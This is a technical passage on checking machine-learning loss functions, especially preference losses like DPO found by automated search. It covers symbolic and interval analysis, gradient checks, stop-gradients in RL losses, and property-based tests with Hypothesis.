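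This happens because the logistic loss is smaller than the exponential one near zero, about 0.69 against 1, so the model can lower the total by spreading the ρ values apart, which shifts weight to the logistic part. Once the values are well spread, σ(V) is nearly 1 and the effect disappears, which may be why models trained with DBAQL still did well. To find the effect with computer algebra, a tester has to write out a small batch with a separate symbol for each pair, and the result holds only for that batch size.

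A value behind a stop-gradient should count as a constant, so the tester replaces it with a new symbol, differentiates, and then puts the value back. For example, if a candidate multiplies the DPO loss by σ(−x), its slope at x = 0 is −0.25 with a stop-gradient on the weight and −0.42 without one. A symbolic translation that drops the detach instruction would therefore give −0.42 when the correct slope is −0.25.

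### Proving a sign with intervals

When computer algebra returns "unknown", interval arithmetic can often still prove the sign of a slope over a bounded range. It replaces x with an interval, and each operation returns an interval that contains every possible result. If the final interval lies entirely below zero, the slope is negative throughout the range.

Suppose a candidate loss subtracts 0.1x² from the DPO loss to reduce the size of the gradient on badly ranked pairs. Its slope is −1/(1 + exp(x)) − 0.2x. For x between −4 and 0, the first term lies between −0.982 and −0.5, and the second between 0 and 0.8. Their sum therefore lies between −0.982 and 0.3, which doesn't determine the slope's sign. The bound is loose because it combines the highest value of the first term, at x = 0, with the highest value of the second, at x = −4.

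Splitting the range in half fixes this:

| Range of x | −1/(1 + exp(x)) | −0.2x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | −0.982 to −0.881 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.582 to −0.081 |
| −2 to 0 | −0.881 to −0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.881 to −0.1 |

Both sums are negative, so the slope is negative for every x from −4 to 0. With β = 0.05, that covers every ρ from −80 to 0. The same method can also prove a fault. For x between −8 and −6, the sum lies between 0.20 and 0.60, so the slope is positive and the loss pushes badly ranked pairs in that range further down.

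A program keeps splitting pieces until it has settled them all or the rest reach a minimum width. Around a point where the slope is exactly zero, such as x ≈ −4.97 here, one small piece always remains undecided. The program must also round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, or rounding errors could invalidate the proof. The number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 pieces per variable, one pair needs 100 evaluations and a batch of four pairs needs 100 million.

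Bounds that are linear functions of the input are often tighter because they account for how terms vary together. George and colleagues tested both methods on 30 verification problems for image classifiers, proving none with plain intervals and six with linear bounds. But an image classifier has hundreds of inputs, and for a loss in one variable, splitting the input interval is usually enough.

### Language models and proof assistants

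A language model that can write a loss function may still be unreliable at deriving its gradients and limits. *ConvexBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related skill by nesting simple functions up to 100 deep and asking four models whether each resulting formula was convex, concave or neither. The models were perfect at depth 2. Accuracy began to fall at depth 5, and by depth 100 GPT-5 had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.2 out of 1. The deepest formulas averaged only 1,912 tokens, so length alone does not explain the decline.

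The models lost track of brackets, or stopped checking each step and guessed. Increasingly, their wrong answers were "neither". A model that always gave that answer would score about 0.17 on this test, close to GPT-5's score. In a gate that required convexity, such mistakes would mostly be false rejections. The group also tried splitting the formula with an ordinary parser and having the model check one piece at a time, seeing only the results that piece depended on. With this method, GPT-5 scored 1.0 at depth 100.

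These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. Most losses are also shallow. The DPO loss, for example, is only four operations deep (negate, exponentiate, add 1, take the logarithm). But SymPy differentiates such formulas by fixed rules and with very little compute, so there is little reason to use a language model for that step. A language model is more useful for rewriting awkward code as a formula or suggesting a proof that other software can check.

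Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a tool that takes a function and returns its derivative, the conditions under which the derivative is valid, and a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. The tool handled all 500 randomly generated test functions in a median of 0.18 seconds each, which is fast enough to run on every candidate in a search.

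The tool accepts only functions of one variable and does not yet cover conditionals, so it cannot handle PADLL or DBAQL. It can also fail to recognize zeros. For 1/(x − x), it gives a derivative valid wherever x − x ≠ 0, which is nowhere. The proof is correct but useless, and one of the 500 test functions had a condition of this kind. A gate that uses such proofs should check that the conditions hold at x = 0 and at a few other points.

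Other work uses Lean to prove results about training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean proofs of two theorems about the shape of a loss. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 7,384 lines of Lean to prove how fast a new training method converges. Lean checked them in 155 seconds. Proofs this long make more sense for a method someone plans to publish than for one of a hundred candidates.

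TorchLean is closer to the code that a search runs. George and colleagues proved that its automatic differentiation computes the exact derivative for the operations it supports, with extra conditions at corners such as relu at zero. For the proof to apply to a candidate, a tester would have to rewrite the candidate in TorchLean or import its graph. Running it there can be very slow. One step of a control experiment took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with its exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. The proof applies to exact real numbers and does not cover the GPU code that performs the training.

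## Comparing the derived gradient with the one the code computes

A tester can evaluate the derived gradient at a set of test inputs and compare it with the gradient that automatic differentiation computes from the code. A finite difference gives a third estimate that uses neither method. To calculate it, the tester runs the loss at two nearby inputs and divides the change in the loss by the distance between them.

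The derived gradient should come from the formula the code is meant to implement, such as the one in the language model's rationale. A formula translated from the code would repeat the code's mistakes. Xia and colleagues built a check with the same purpose into POISE. Before full training, the check compares each implementation with the intended algorithm and sends any that don't match back for a limited number of revisions.

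The pattern of disagreement helps to locate a fault. When automatic differentiation and the finite difference agree with each other but not with the derived gradient, the code computes a different function from the intended one. When only automatic differentiation differs, the loss has the right values but something blocks its gradient, usually a stop-gradient or a corner. When only the finite difference differs, the step size or number format may be unsuitable, or the code may contain a deliberate stop-gradient.

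Occasionally the framework itself computes the wrong gradient. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, compared finite differences with two modes of automatic differentiation on the functions of four frameworks, including PyTorch. They found 173 bugs, and developers confirmed 144 of them. One was in PyTorch's hardshrink function, which sets small inputs to zero. When its threshold is 0, the function returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At an input of 0, the finite difference correctly gave 1, but both modes of automatic differentiation gave 0.

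### The error of a finite difference

The usual choice is the central difference:

D(h) = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

The Taylor expansion around x is f(x ± h) = f(x) ± hf′(x) + h²f″(x)/2 ± h³f‴(x)/6 + …. Subtracting f(x − h) from f(x + h) cancels the terms with even powers of h, and dividing by 2h leaves f′(x) + h²f‴(x)/6 + …. The terms after f′(x) are the truncation error, which grows with h² when h is small.

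A smaller step reduces that error but magnifies rounding. The computer stores each loss value with a relative error of up to u, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic and 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit. Two such errors divided by 2h add up to at most u|f|/h, so the total is roughly

E(h) = h²|f‴|/6 + u|f|/h

Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the best step, h³ = 3u|f|/|f‴|. For the DPO loss at x = 1, f is 0.313, f′ is −0.269 and f‴ is −0.091, which gives these results:

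| Arithmetic | Best h | Error at best h | Error at h = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.00001 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 32-bit | 0.0085 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.019 |

PyTorch's built-in gradcheck function compares automatic differentiation with central differences. According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), it shifts one input at a time and rebuilds the full matrix of slopes, one for each output-input pair. A faster mode compares a single random combination of those slopes. The defaults in PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* are a step of 10⁻⁶, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and a relative tolerance of 10⁻³. These tolerances allow a difference of about 0.0003 for a slope of −0.269. The 32-bit error in the table can be nearly 70 times that, so a correct loss could easily fail. The documentation therefore specifies double precision (64 bits).

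In the PyTorch forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a user ran into this problem with an ordinary linear layer. One slope was 0.1128 by automatic differentiation and 0.0894 by finite difference. Neighboring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so dividing their differences by 2 × 10⁻⁶ can give only multiples of about 0.0298, and 0.0894 is three times that. The advice was to switch to 64 bits or raise the step to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, but the user found that only 10⁻² worked.

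Passing 64-bit inputs is not enough if the candidate converts them to lower precision internally. Yang and colleagues describe a function that converts its input to 16 bits before summing. At an input of 16, a shift of 0.0001 disappears in the conversion, so the finite difference is 0 even though the slope is 1. A tester therefore has to remove such conversions for this comparison and test them separately.

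The default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is also too loose for many preference losses. At x = 10 and β = 0.05, the DPO loss has a slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with respect to each log-probability, well below that tolerance. Code that returned zero or the wrong sign there would pass. In 64-bit arithmetic, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is still above the rounding error for a loss of this size.

Corners cause disagreements too, since no single slope is correct there. Yang and colleagues filter them out by sampling five neighboring points and discarding the case if the slope changes between them. That makes sense for testing a framework. For the loss max(0, −x), however, the filter would discard the mismatch at x = 0 between PyTorch's slope of 0 and the −½ from the other two methods, which is the sign that training cannot start. (Masked branches, which can produce a NaN gradient beside a correct loss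 value, need the low-precision tests.)

### Stop-gradients and losses whose value is uninformative

In the definition used in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), a stop-gradient sg[x] has the value x and a derivative of zero. Reinforcement learning code relies on it because the reward for an answer is just a number, with no formula linking it to the model's parameters. Shen and colleagues derive the standard way around this: the gradient of the average reward equals the average of the reward times the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of the sampled answer. Replacing the reward with the advantage A reduces noise. The code then needs an expression whose gradient is that of −A log p, and a common one is

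L = −A × exp(log p − sg[log p])

In the loss L = −A · exp(log p − sg[log p]), the exponent is always zero, so the ratio exp(log p − sg[log p]) is always 1 and L is always −A. But automatic differentiation treats the second log p as a constant, so the derivative of the ratio with respect to log p is 1, and the derivative of L is −A. A GRPO trainer published on Hugging Face implements this ratio with PyTorch's detach, and EasyDeL, a JAX training library, implements it with stop_gradient.

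For a token with probability 0.25 (log p = −1.386) and an advantage of +2, the loss is −2 and its slope with respect to log p is also −2, so gradient descent raises log p. If an update raises it by 0.2, the probability becomes 0.305, but the loss is still −2. In GRPO, the advantages in a group average to zero, so for answers of equal length this part of the loss is 0 however good the model is.

A finite difference run on this code evaluates the loss at two nearby values of log p, gets −2 both times and returns a slope of 0. Automatic differentiation gives −2, so gradcheck reports a failure even though the loss is correct. If a candidate leaves out the stop-gradient, automatic differentiation also gives 0 and gradcheck passes, but a model trained with that loss cannot learn.

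The tester can fix this with the same substitution that handles stop-gradients in computer algebra. They write the loss as f(a, b) = −2 exp(a − b), differentiate with respect to a, and only then set b equal to a. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) defines its training objective in this order.

A test program can do the same without rewriting the candidate. It runs the code once, records every value that passes through detach, and reuses those values in the two shifted runs. The finite difference is then −2. This version accepts the candidate's stop-gradients wherever they are, so the tester still needs the derived gradient to check their placement.

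Tests of the loss value are useless here because a constant never rises as log p rises and has a lower bound, so it satisfies both properties whatever its gradient. The tester has to test the gradient with respect to log p instead. It must be negative when A is positive and positive when A is negative, and its size must stay within some multiple of |A|.

Two losses can also have different values but the same gradient. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the ratio form with the simpler −sg[A] × log p. In the example, the simpler loss has a value of 2.77 and the ratio form has a value of −2, but both have a slope of −2. The slopes differ once the model moves away from the version that generated the answers. If log p rises by 0.2 while the old copy stays fixed, the ratio form's slope becomes −2.44 and the simpler form's stays at −2. Some training code reuses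 each batch of answers for several updates, so the test points should include ratios other than 1.

### Faults the comparison catches

The table gives slopes for correct and faulty code. The DPO slopes are with respect to x, except where the row names a log-probability. Slopes for the other losses are with respect to log p. The finite differences come from running the code unchanged, without recorded values.

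| Code under test | Derived | Automatic | Finite difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO at x = 0, correct | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DPO at x = 0, preferred and rejected answers swapped | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO at x = 0, rejected answer detached (slope in its log-probability, β = 0.05) | +0.025 | 0 | +0.025 |
| Ratio loss, A = +2, correct | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Ratio loss, A = +2, no stop-gradient | −2 | 0 | 0 |
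| Ratio loss, A = +2, subtraction reversed | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| PPO loss without the min, A = +2, r = 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped-ratio loss, A = +2, p = 0.25, ratio not detached | −2 | +0.77 | +0.77 |

Detaching the rejected answer's term from the gradient computation leaves the value of the DPO loss correct at every input, but training then never directly lowers that answer's probability. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes the value everywhere except at x = 0, where training starts. Reversing the subtraction in the ratio loss leaves the value at −2 but reverses the direction of the update.

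*ECHO* (2026) writes PPO's clipped objective as a piecewise function. When the advantage is positive, the objective is flat only where r exceeds 1 + ε, because the token has already become likely enough. A candidate loss that clips r but omits the min is also flat below 1 − ε. At r = 0.5, for example, a token that training should favor has lost half its probability, and the clipping removes the gradient that would restore it.

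The last row of the table concerns CISPO, a loss that EasyDeL also offers. CISPO multiplies log p by the advantage and by the ratio, which is capped from above and should act only as a weight. If a candidate did not detach the ratio, the loss value would be the same, but the product rule would add a term and make the slope −2(1 + log p), which is +0.77 at p = 0.25. The slope would then have the wrong sign for every token with a probability below about 0.37.

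**Wrong reduction over tokens.** In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) describes a fault in the GRPO code of TRL, Hugging Face's training library. One line in a correction term replaced each token's ratio with the average over the sequence, so two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would both have received 1. The training loss fell normally, and a contributor found the fault only by comparing the code with the published specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have exposed it. Comparing gradients on a short sequence with unequal ratios would have exposed it before training, but only if the gradient was derived from the right formula. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole sequence by design, and Swift's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* lists the two as settings of the same option.

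A related fault appears when a program splits a batch into parts. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that several training frameworks averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results. If one part has 10 tokens and another has 90, each token in the short part gets nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Correcting this fault alone raised a model's average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about as large as the spread between repeated runs. A test must use parts of unequal length, because equal lengths hide the fault, and should split the batch as training will. Finding faults further from the loss takes a step-by-step comparison of whole training frameworks. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) reports 17 faults found this way.

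### A wrong formula coded correctly

All three gradients agree when the code faithfully implements a bad formula. For example, the reversed label-smoothing loss from the 2024 search passes if the tester takes the formula from the code. Comparing that formula with the textbook one would expose the mistake, but a new loss has no textbook formula.

People make such mistakes too. Many reinforcement learning losses include a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the trained model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) identifies open-source projects and published pseudocode that estimate the divergence from sampled answers and differentiate the estimate as a loss. Although the estimate equals the divergence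 on average, its gradient does not average to the gradient of the divergence.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the reference model gives each 0.5, and one parameter θ sets the log-odds of the first answer. The slope of log π with respect to θ is 0.2 for the first answer and −0.8 for the second. Since π_ref is fixed, the penalty log(π/π_ref) has the same slopes, and algebra, automatic differentiation and finite differences all confirm them. Their average over sampled answers is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the penalty only adds noise to the gradient, whereas the true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.22.

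The missing part of the gradient comes from sampling, because changing θ also changes how often the model gives each answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) separates the two parts of the gradient and shows that adding the estimate to the reward, instead of the loss, supplies the sampling part. Here that part is the entire 0.22. Tang and Munos also give a version that works as a loss, sg[log(π/π_ref)] × log π.

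Another common estimate, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1, has an average gradient of 0.30 in this example, which is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. The Hugging Face trainer uses this form. It still pulls the model toward the reference, but Tang and Munos show that combining it with a reward leads to a different final model. Because working trainers use it, a search should report the mismatch rather than reject the candidate.

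To detect either error, the tester has to include the sampling in the test. When there are only two possible answers, a program can compute the exact divergence at θ + h and θ − h and take the central difference, which is 0.22. It can then compare that with the probability-weighted average of the candidate's gradient over both answers. The tester must know that the penalty was meant to be a KL divergence, which may not be clear from the candidate's code alone.

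## Random tests of sign, monotonicity and bounds

A gradient comparison needs a formula for what the code should compute, and a newly invented loss may not come with a reliable one. Property-based testing needs only the code and a rule, such as "the loss never rises as ρ rises". It can check the value of the loss as well as its gradient, and some faults show up only in the value.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

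*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing as a Haskell library of about 300 lines. The programmer writes a property as a function that returns true or false, and a generator supplies random inputs, 100 by default. One example tests the false property that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the original order. The property failed on the first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining and then reversing them gives [1, −2, 2], while reversing each and then joining them gives [2, 1, −2].

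Passing 100 tests can be very weak evidence that a function is correct if the inputs are too easy. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. The function passed, but 81 of the 100 lists had at most one element, because longer random lists are rarely sorted. They then wrote a generator that builds sorted lists directly. They also found that the errors their tests exposed were split about evenly between the program, the property and the generator, so a failed test doesn't prove that the program is wrong.

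The usual Python library is Hypothesis, which also generates 100 random inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it, which means looking for a simpler input that still fails. MacIver (2019), who created the library, describes a greedy search that tries one simplification after another and stops when none of them works. This search can stop before it finds the simplest failing input. In an example that MacIver (2020) discusses, that input is probably (0, 4, 0), but some runs ended at (5, 6, 5) and one at (−114, −114, −26354).

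### A test for a preference loss

This test checks that the loss never rises when the model makes the preferred answer more likely:

```python
import torch
from types import SimpleNamespace as NS
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

ref = st.floats(-800, -100)    # log-probability under the reference model
move = st.floats(-100, 100)    # change made by training

def run(pc, pr, rc, rr, beta=0.05):
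    t = [torch.tensor([v], dtype=torch.float64) for v in (pc, pr, rc, rr)]
    return loss(NS(beta=beta), *t).item()

@settings(max_examples=1000)
@given(rc=ref, rr=ref, m=move, a=move, b=move)
def test_loss_never_rises(rc, rr, m, a, b):
    a, b = sorted([a, b])
    low = run(rc + a, rr + m, rc, rr)
    high = run(rc + b, rr + m, rc, rr)
    assert high <= low + 1e-9
```

Here `rc` and `rr` are the reference log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Training changes the rejected answer's log-probability by `m` and the preferred answer's by either `a` or `b`, so ρ is a − m in the first run and b − m in the second. The 1e-9 allows for rounding.

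An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so 300 tokens averaging −1 each give −300. The reference values are capped at −100 so that a rise of 100 can't push a log-probability above zero, which would mean a probability above 1. Drawing all four log-probabilities independently and uniformly between −800 and −100 would be simpler, but ρ would then usually be in the hundreds. At β = 0.05, about 4% of those draws would have x between −1 and 1, where training starts, compared with about 19% of draws from the generator above.

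Each range also needs a limit at both ends because Hypothesis' generator of decimal numbers can otherwise produce infinities and NaN, according to its *Strategies Reference*. An example in Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* shows that even the rule x = −(−x) fails on NaN, because NaN does not equal itself. A loss can still return NaN for ordinary inputs, so the form of the assertion matters. Both `<=` and `>` give false when either side is NaN. The assertion `high <= low + 1e-9` therefore fails on NaN, while a test that fails only if `high > low` would wrongly pass.

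### PADLL: correct slopes, wrong values

PADLL, the loss that multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 for ρ ≥ 0 and by 0.45 for ρ < 0, passes every random test of its gradient. The slope with respect to x is negative everywhere, including just below zero (−0.225) and at zero (−0.45). A finite difference reveals the jump only if its two inputs fall on opposite sides of zero. With a step of 10⁻⁶ and x drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, this happens about once in 10 million draws.

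The monotonicity test compares values, so it can fail. A simple failing case has an unmoved rejected answer and a preferred answer that moves by −1 in one run and 0 in the other. The loss is 0.323 at ρ = −1 and 0.624 at ρ = 0. Just below zero it is 0.312, and a correctly ranked pair costs more than that until

0.9 × log(1 + exp(−x)) = 0.45 × log 2

This gives 1 + exp(−x) = √2, so x = log(1 + √2) ≈ 0.88, or ρ ≈ 17.6 at β = 0.05. Below that point, a pair the model ranks correctly has a higher loss than one it has barely misranked.

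The jump doesn't affect training. Adding 0.312 to the loss for every negative ρ would remove it without changing any gradients, and the resulting curve never rises. But the jump could mislead anyone watching the average loss. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.624, and if ρ fell slightly below zero for half of them, the average would drop to about 0.47 even though the model had got worse.

The smaller slope below zero affects training. When 60% of raters prefer the same answer in a pair, the PADLL loss averaged over their labels has one minimum at x ≈ 1.10, on the side the majority prefers, and another, with a higher loss, at x ≈ −0.29. Gradient descent can leave the pair at the second minimum if other updates push x below zero early in training. The second minimum disappears once agreement reaches two thirds. Given PADLL's results on AlpacaEval 2.0, neither finding is a reason to reject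 it.

### How many draws are enough

If a fraction p of inputs fails, the probability that n independent draws include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a random draw fails the test is 1%, the default of 100 draws finds a failure 63% of the time, and 299 draws are needed to reach 95%. A run of 1,000 passes shows with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

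For a given loss, p depends on the generator. PADLL fails only when one x lies between −1.10 and 0 and the other between 0 and 0.88, though not for every such pair. The table gives PADLL's failure rate in the test above when the three moves are drawn uniformly from different ranges.

| Largest move of a log-probability | Range of x at β = 0.05 | Draws that fail | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
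| 20 | −2 to 2 | 16% | 18 |
| 100 | −10 to 10 | 0.89% | 337 |
| 1,000 | −100 to 100 | 0.009% | about 31,800 |

A narrow range can miss faults. The candidate that subtracts 0.1x² from the DPO loss has the wrong slope only below x ≈ −4.97, so a generator limited to x between −2 and 2 would never find the fault. A tester can draw all three moves from the narrow range half the time and from the wider range the other half. Then 35 draws are enough for PADLL with the ranges of 20 and 100. These counts are only a guide for Hypothesis, which does not draw uniformly. According to its changelog, for example, it searches for "interesting constants" to use as inputs.

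Claessen and Hughes write that random testing works best when the inputs are distributed like real data. For a loss function, real data can be a poor guide because x changes so much during training. In their movie-review experiment with the DiscoPOP loss, Lu and colleagues found that 92% of the training pairs had x above 1.44 and 6% had x below −2.37, with only 1.35% in between. All of PADLL's failures lie in this middle range, but a test that drew two values from that distribution would get both in the range less than twice in 10,000 tries. Yet every pair starts training in this range, at x = 0.

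Random tests can miss important inputs. For example, a random draw will almost never give exactly ρ = 0, where the loss max(0, −x) has no gradient in PyTorch. Hypothesis' *API Reference* describes a decorator, `@example`, for fixed inputs that run before any random ones. It can be used to test ρ = 0 and a batch of one. Hypothesis does not shrink these inputs, and if one fails, it stops without trying random ones.

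When a loss depends on x alone, an even grid works better than random inputs. PyTorch can evaluate PADLL at 2,001 points from x = −10 to x = 10 in a single call, and comparing neighboring values finds the jump every time. Random inputs are more useful when the result depends on many numbers, such as four log-probabilities for each pair in a batch, plus β.

### Signs and bounds

A sign test uses automatic differentiation to compute the slope at each random input and checks that it isn't positive. Large faults are easy to find this way. The reversed label-smoothing loss from the 2024 search has a positive slope for every x above −0.2, about half the range from −10 to 10, so five uniform draws from that range would detect the fault 97% of the time.

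A random test cannot establish that a bound exists, because any continuous function is bounded on a finite range. It can only check a specific bound, such as whether the loss never falls below 0 or the absolute slope never exceeds 100. The first check would flag robust DPO, whose loss becomes negative at x ≈ 1.55, so a failure should lead the tester to examine the limit from computer algebra rather than reject the loss.

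Shrinking can also make a bound failure look trivial, which is known in Hypothesis as the threshold problem. CELL, the equal blend of logistic and exponential losses, breaks a limit of 100 on the size of the slope. The failing whole-number ρ closest to zero is −106, where the slope is −100.7. At ρ = −200 the slope is about −11,000, but a reader who saw only the simplest failure might conclude that the limit was slightly too strict. The test should therefore record the largest violation found along with the simplest input.

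### Changing β without changing x

The most productive metamorphic relation for preference losses is probably that doubling β and halving every ρ leaves the loss unchanged. The table shows the results of testing this relation on the seven discovered losses as GPT-4 coded them, using a batch of two pairs whose answers are equally likely under the reference model.

| Loss | β = 0.05, ρ = 2 and −2 | β = 0.1, ρ = 1 and −1 | Where the code uses ρ without β |
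|---|---|---|---|
| PFL | 3.032 | 2.078 | everywhere |
| DBAQL | 0.695 | 0.732 | variance that sets the blend |
| AQFL | 0.830 | 0.839 | distance that sets the blend |
| DiscoPOP | 0.831 | 0.838 | weight σ(ρ) on the exponential part |
| AQL | 0.8440 | 0.8421 | offset inside the blend weight |
| CELL | 0.850 | 0.850 | nowhere |
| PADLL | 0.457 | 0.457 | only in the sign of ρ, which β cannot change |

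The first five losses fail. Three of them change by less than 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 would miss them. In 64-bit arithmetic the tolerance can be as small as 10⁻⁹.

Lu and colleagues corrected these five losses by hand, replacing the bare ρ in the intermediate steps with βρ/0.05. This leaves each loss unchanged at β = 0.05, the value at which the search had scored it, and makes the result depend only on the product βρ.

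PFL fails another relation that this correction doesn't address. Adding the same amount to the preferred answer's log-probability under both models leaves ρ unchanged, so the loss should not change. But PFL switches formulas according to which answer has the higher probability under the trained model. At ρ = 0, its loss is 0.35 with a slope in ρ of −0.25 if the preferred answer is more likely, and 2 with a slope of −2 if the rejected answer is more likely. According to a comment in GPT-4's code, this is intended to emphasize incorrect predictions, so the dependence is deliberate. The dependence is still worth reporting. PFL had the lowest AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of the seven, 8.2% against GPT-4.

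### Permuting, duplicating and splitting batches

Three relations test how a loss handles a batch:

- **Permute:** shuffling the pairs leaves the average loss unchanged.
- **Duplicate:** including every pair twice leaves the average loss unchanged.
- **Split:** the average over the whole batch equals the average over its parts, weighted by their sizes.

All seven discovered losses pass the first test. DBAQL fails the second because PyTorch's variance divides by n − 1, so the variance changes when the same pairs are listed twice. For two pairs with ρ values of 1 and −1, it falls from 2 to 1.33, and at β = 0.05 the average loss rises from 0.730 to 0.758. AQFL uses a standard deviation and fails for the same reason.

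The split relation matters more in practice, because training code routinely divides a batch among processors. For four pairs with ρ = 10, 9, −9 and −10, the DBAQL loss is 0.73 on the whole batch, but 0.87 if one processor gets the two positive values and another gets the two negative ones. In the movie-review experiment, each update used 64 pairs, but each processor handled two at a time, so DBAQL computed its variance from only two values. AQL also fails this relation because it uses the batch average, but splitting a batch with ρ = 2 and −2 changes its loss by only about 0.000002, which deserves a note at most.

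With a batch of one, n − 1 is zero and PyTorch returns NaN for the variance, so DBAQL and AQFL return NaN whatever ρ is. The monotonicity test above runs one pair at a time, so both losses would fail it on the first input. Rejecting AQFL for this would be a mistake, because it had the highest win rate against GPT-4 after adjustment for answer length, 15.6%, of all the losses that Lu and colleagues compared on AlpacaEval 2.0. The main test should use the batch sizes that training will use. A separate test can try a batch of one, which may occur in practice if the last batch of a dataset is incomplete.

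With larger batches, the monotonicity test can also catch DBAQL's wrong-signed gradient, which appeared in the symbolic derivation for pairs with ρ = 1 and −1. If the second pair's ρ improves from −1 to 0, the average loss rises from 0.730 to 0.792. To catch this, the test should change one pair at a time and compare the average losses.

### How well language models write such tests

A search could also use a language model to write the properties and generators, but early results were poor. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* that GPT-4, the best model they tried, wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties stated in Python library documentation.

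Two years later, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, let a model run its tests and revise them. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, reads a Python module, proposes properties based on claims in the code or its documentation, writes Hypothesis tests and decides whether each failure is a real bug. It produced 984 bug reports from 933 modules in 100 packages, at an average of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers.

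One of the bugs resembles a fault in a loss function. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has a function that draws from the Wald distribution, which cannot produce negative numbers. The agent tested this lower bound and found negative results, caused by rounding when the code subtracted nearly equal numbers. The developers accepted a fix. The false alarms often came from misjudging what the developers intended. For example, the agent assumed that a class based on Python's dictionary should behave like one, but the developers had already said that it shouldn't.

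*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary tests of chosen examples. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote both kinds of test for 16 short programs with known bugs at unusual inputs. Each kind found 11 of the bugs, and together they found 13. Before counting, the group removed faulty tests by hand, which eliminated 7 of 146 property-based tests and 48 of 468 example tests.

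Several of the missed bugs appeared only on inputs outside the generator's range. One program gave wrong answers for zero and negative numbers, but the inputs in every property-based test the model wrote for it started at 1. The example tests found the bug because they included 0, −1 and −7. In another case, the property-based tests found the bug because their inputs went up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35. Sixteen programs are too few to rank the two methods, but the failures support combining fixed inputs with random ones and checking the range of any generator that a model writes.

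Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They ran the agent of Maaz and colleagues with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including PyTorch, JAX, two compilers and two databases. They filed 180 bug reports. Developers have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the other 68. Of the 109 confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had also been reported by other people. Only 24 of the 180 reports were for crashes or hangs. The rest were for wrong results, which a test can find only if it specifies what the result should satisfy.

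On 50 PyTorch functions, the agent's tests reached 1.1 times as many code branches in 12 hours as one purpose-built fuzzer and 1.4 times as many as another. Fuzzers are programs that run code on many inputs, mainly to make it crash. On the compilers and the PostgreSQL database, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% of the best fuzzer's coverage.

Few of the 180 reports were rejected, but a model had discarded the false alarms and the researchers had reproduced each remaining bug before filing it, so the low rejection rate doesn't show how often a failing test indicates a bug. In a separate run, Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 distinct failures from the agent's finished tests and found that only 9 were genuine. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. A search that rejected every candidate that failed a model-written test could discard many good losses.

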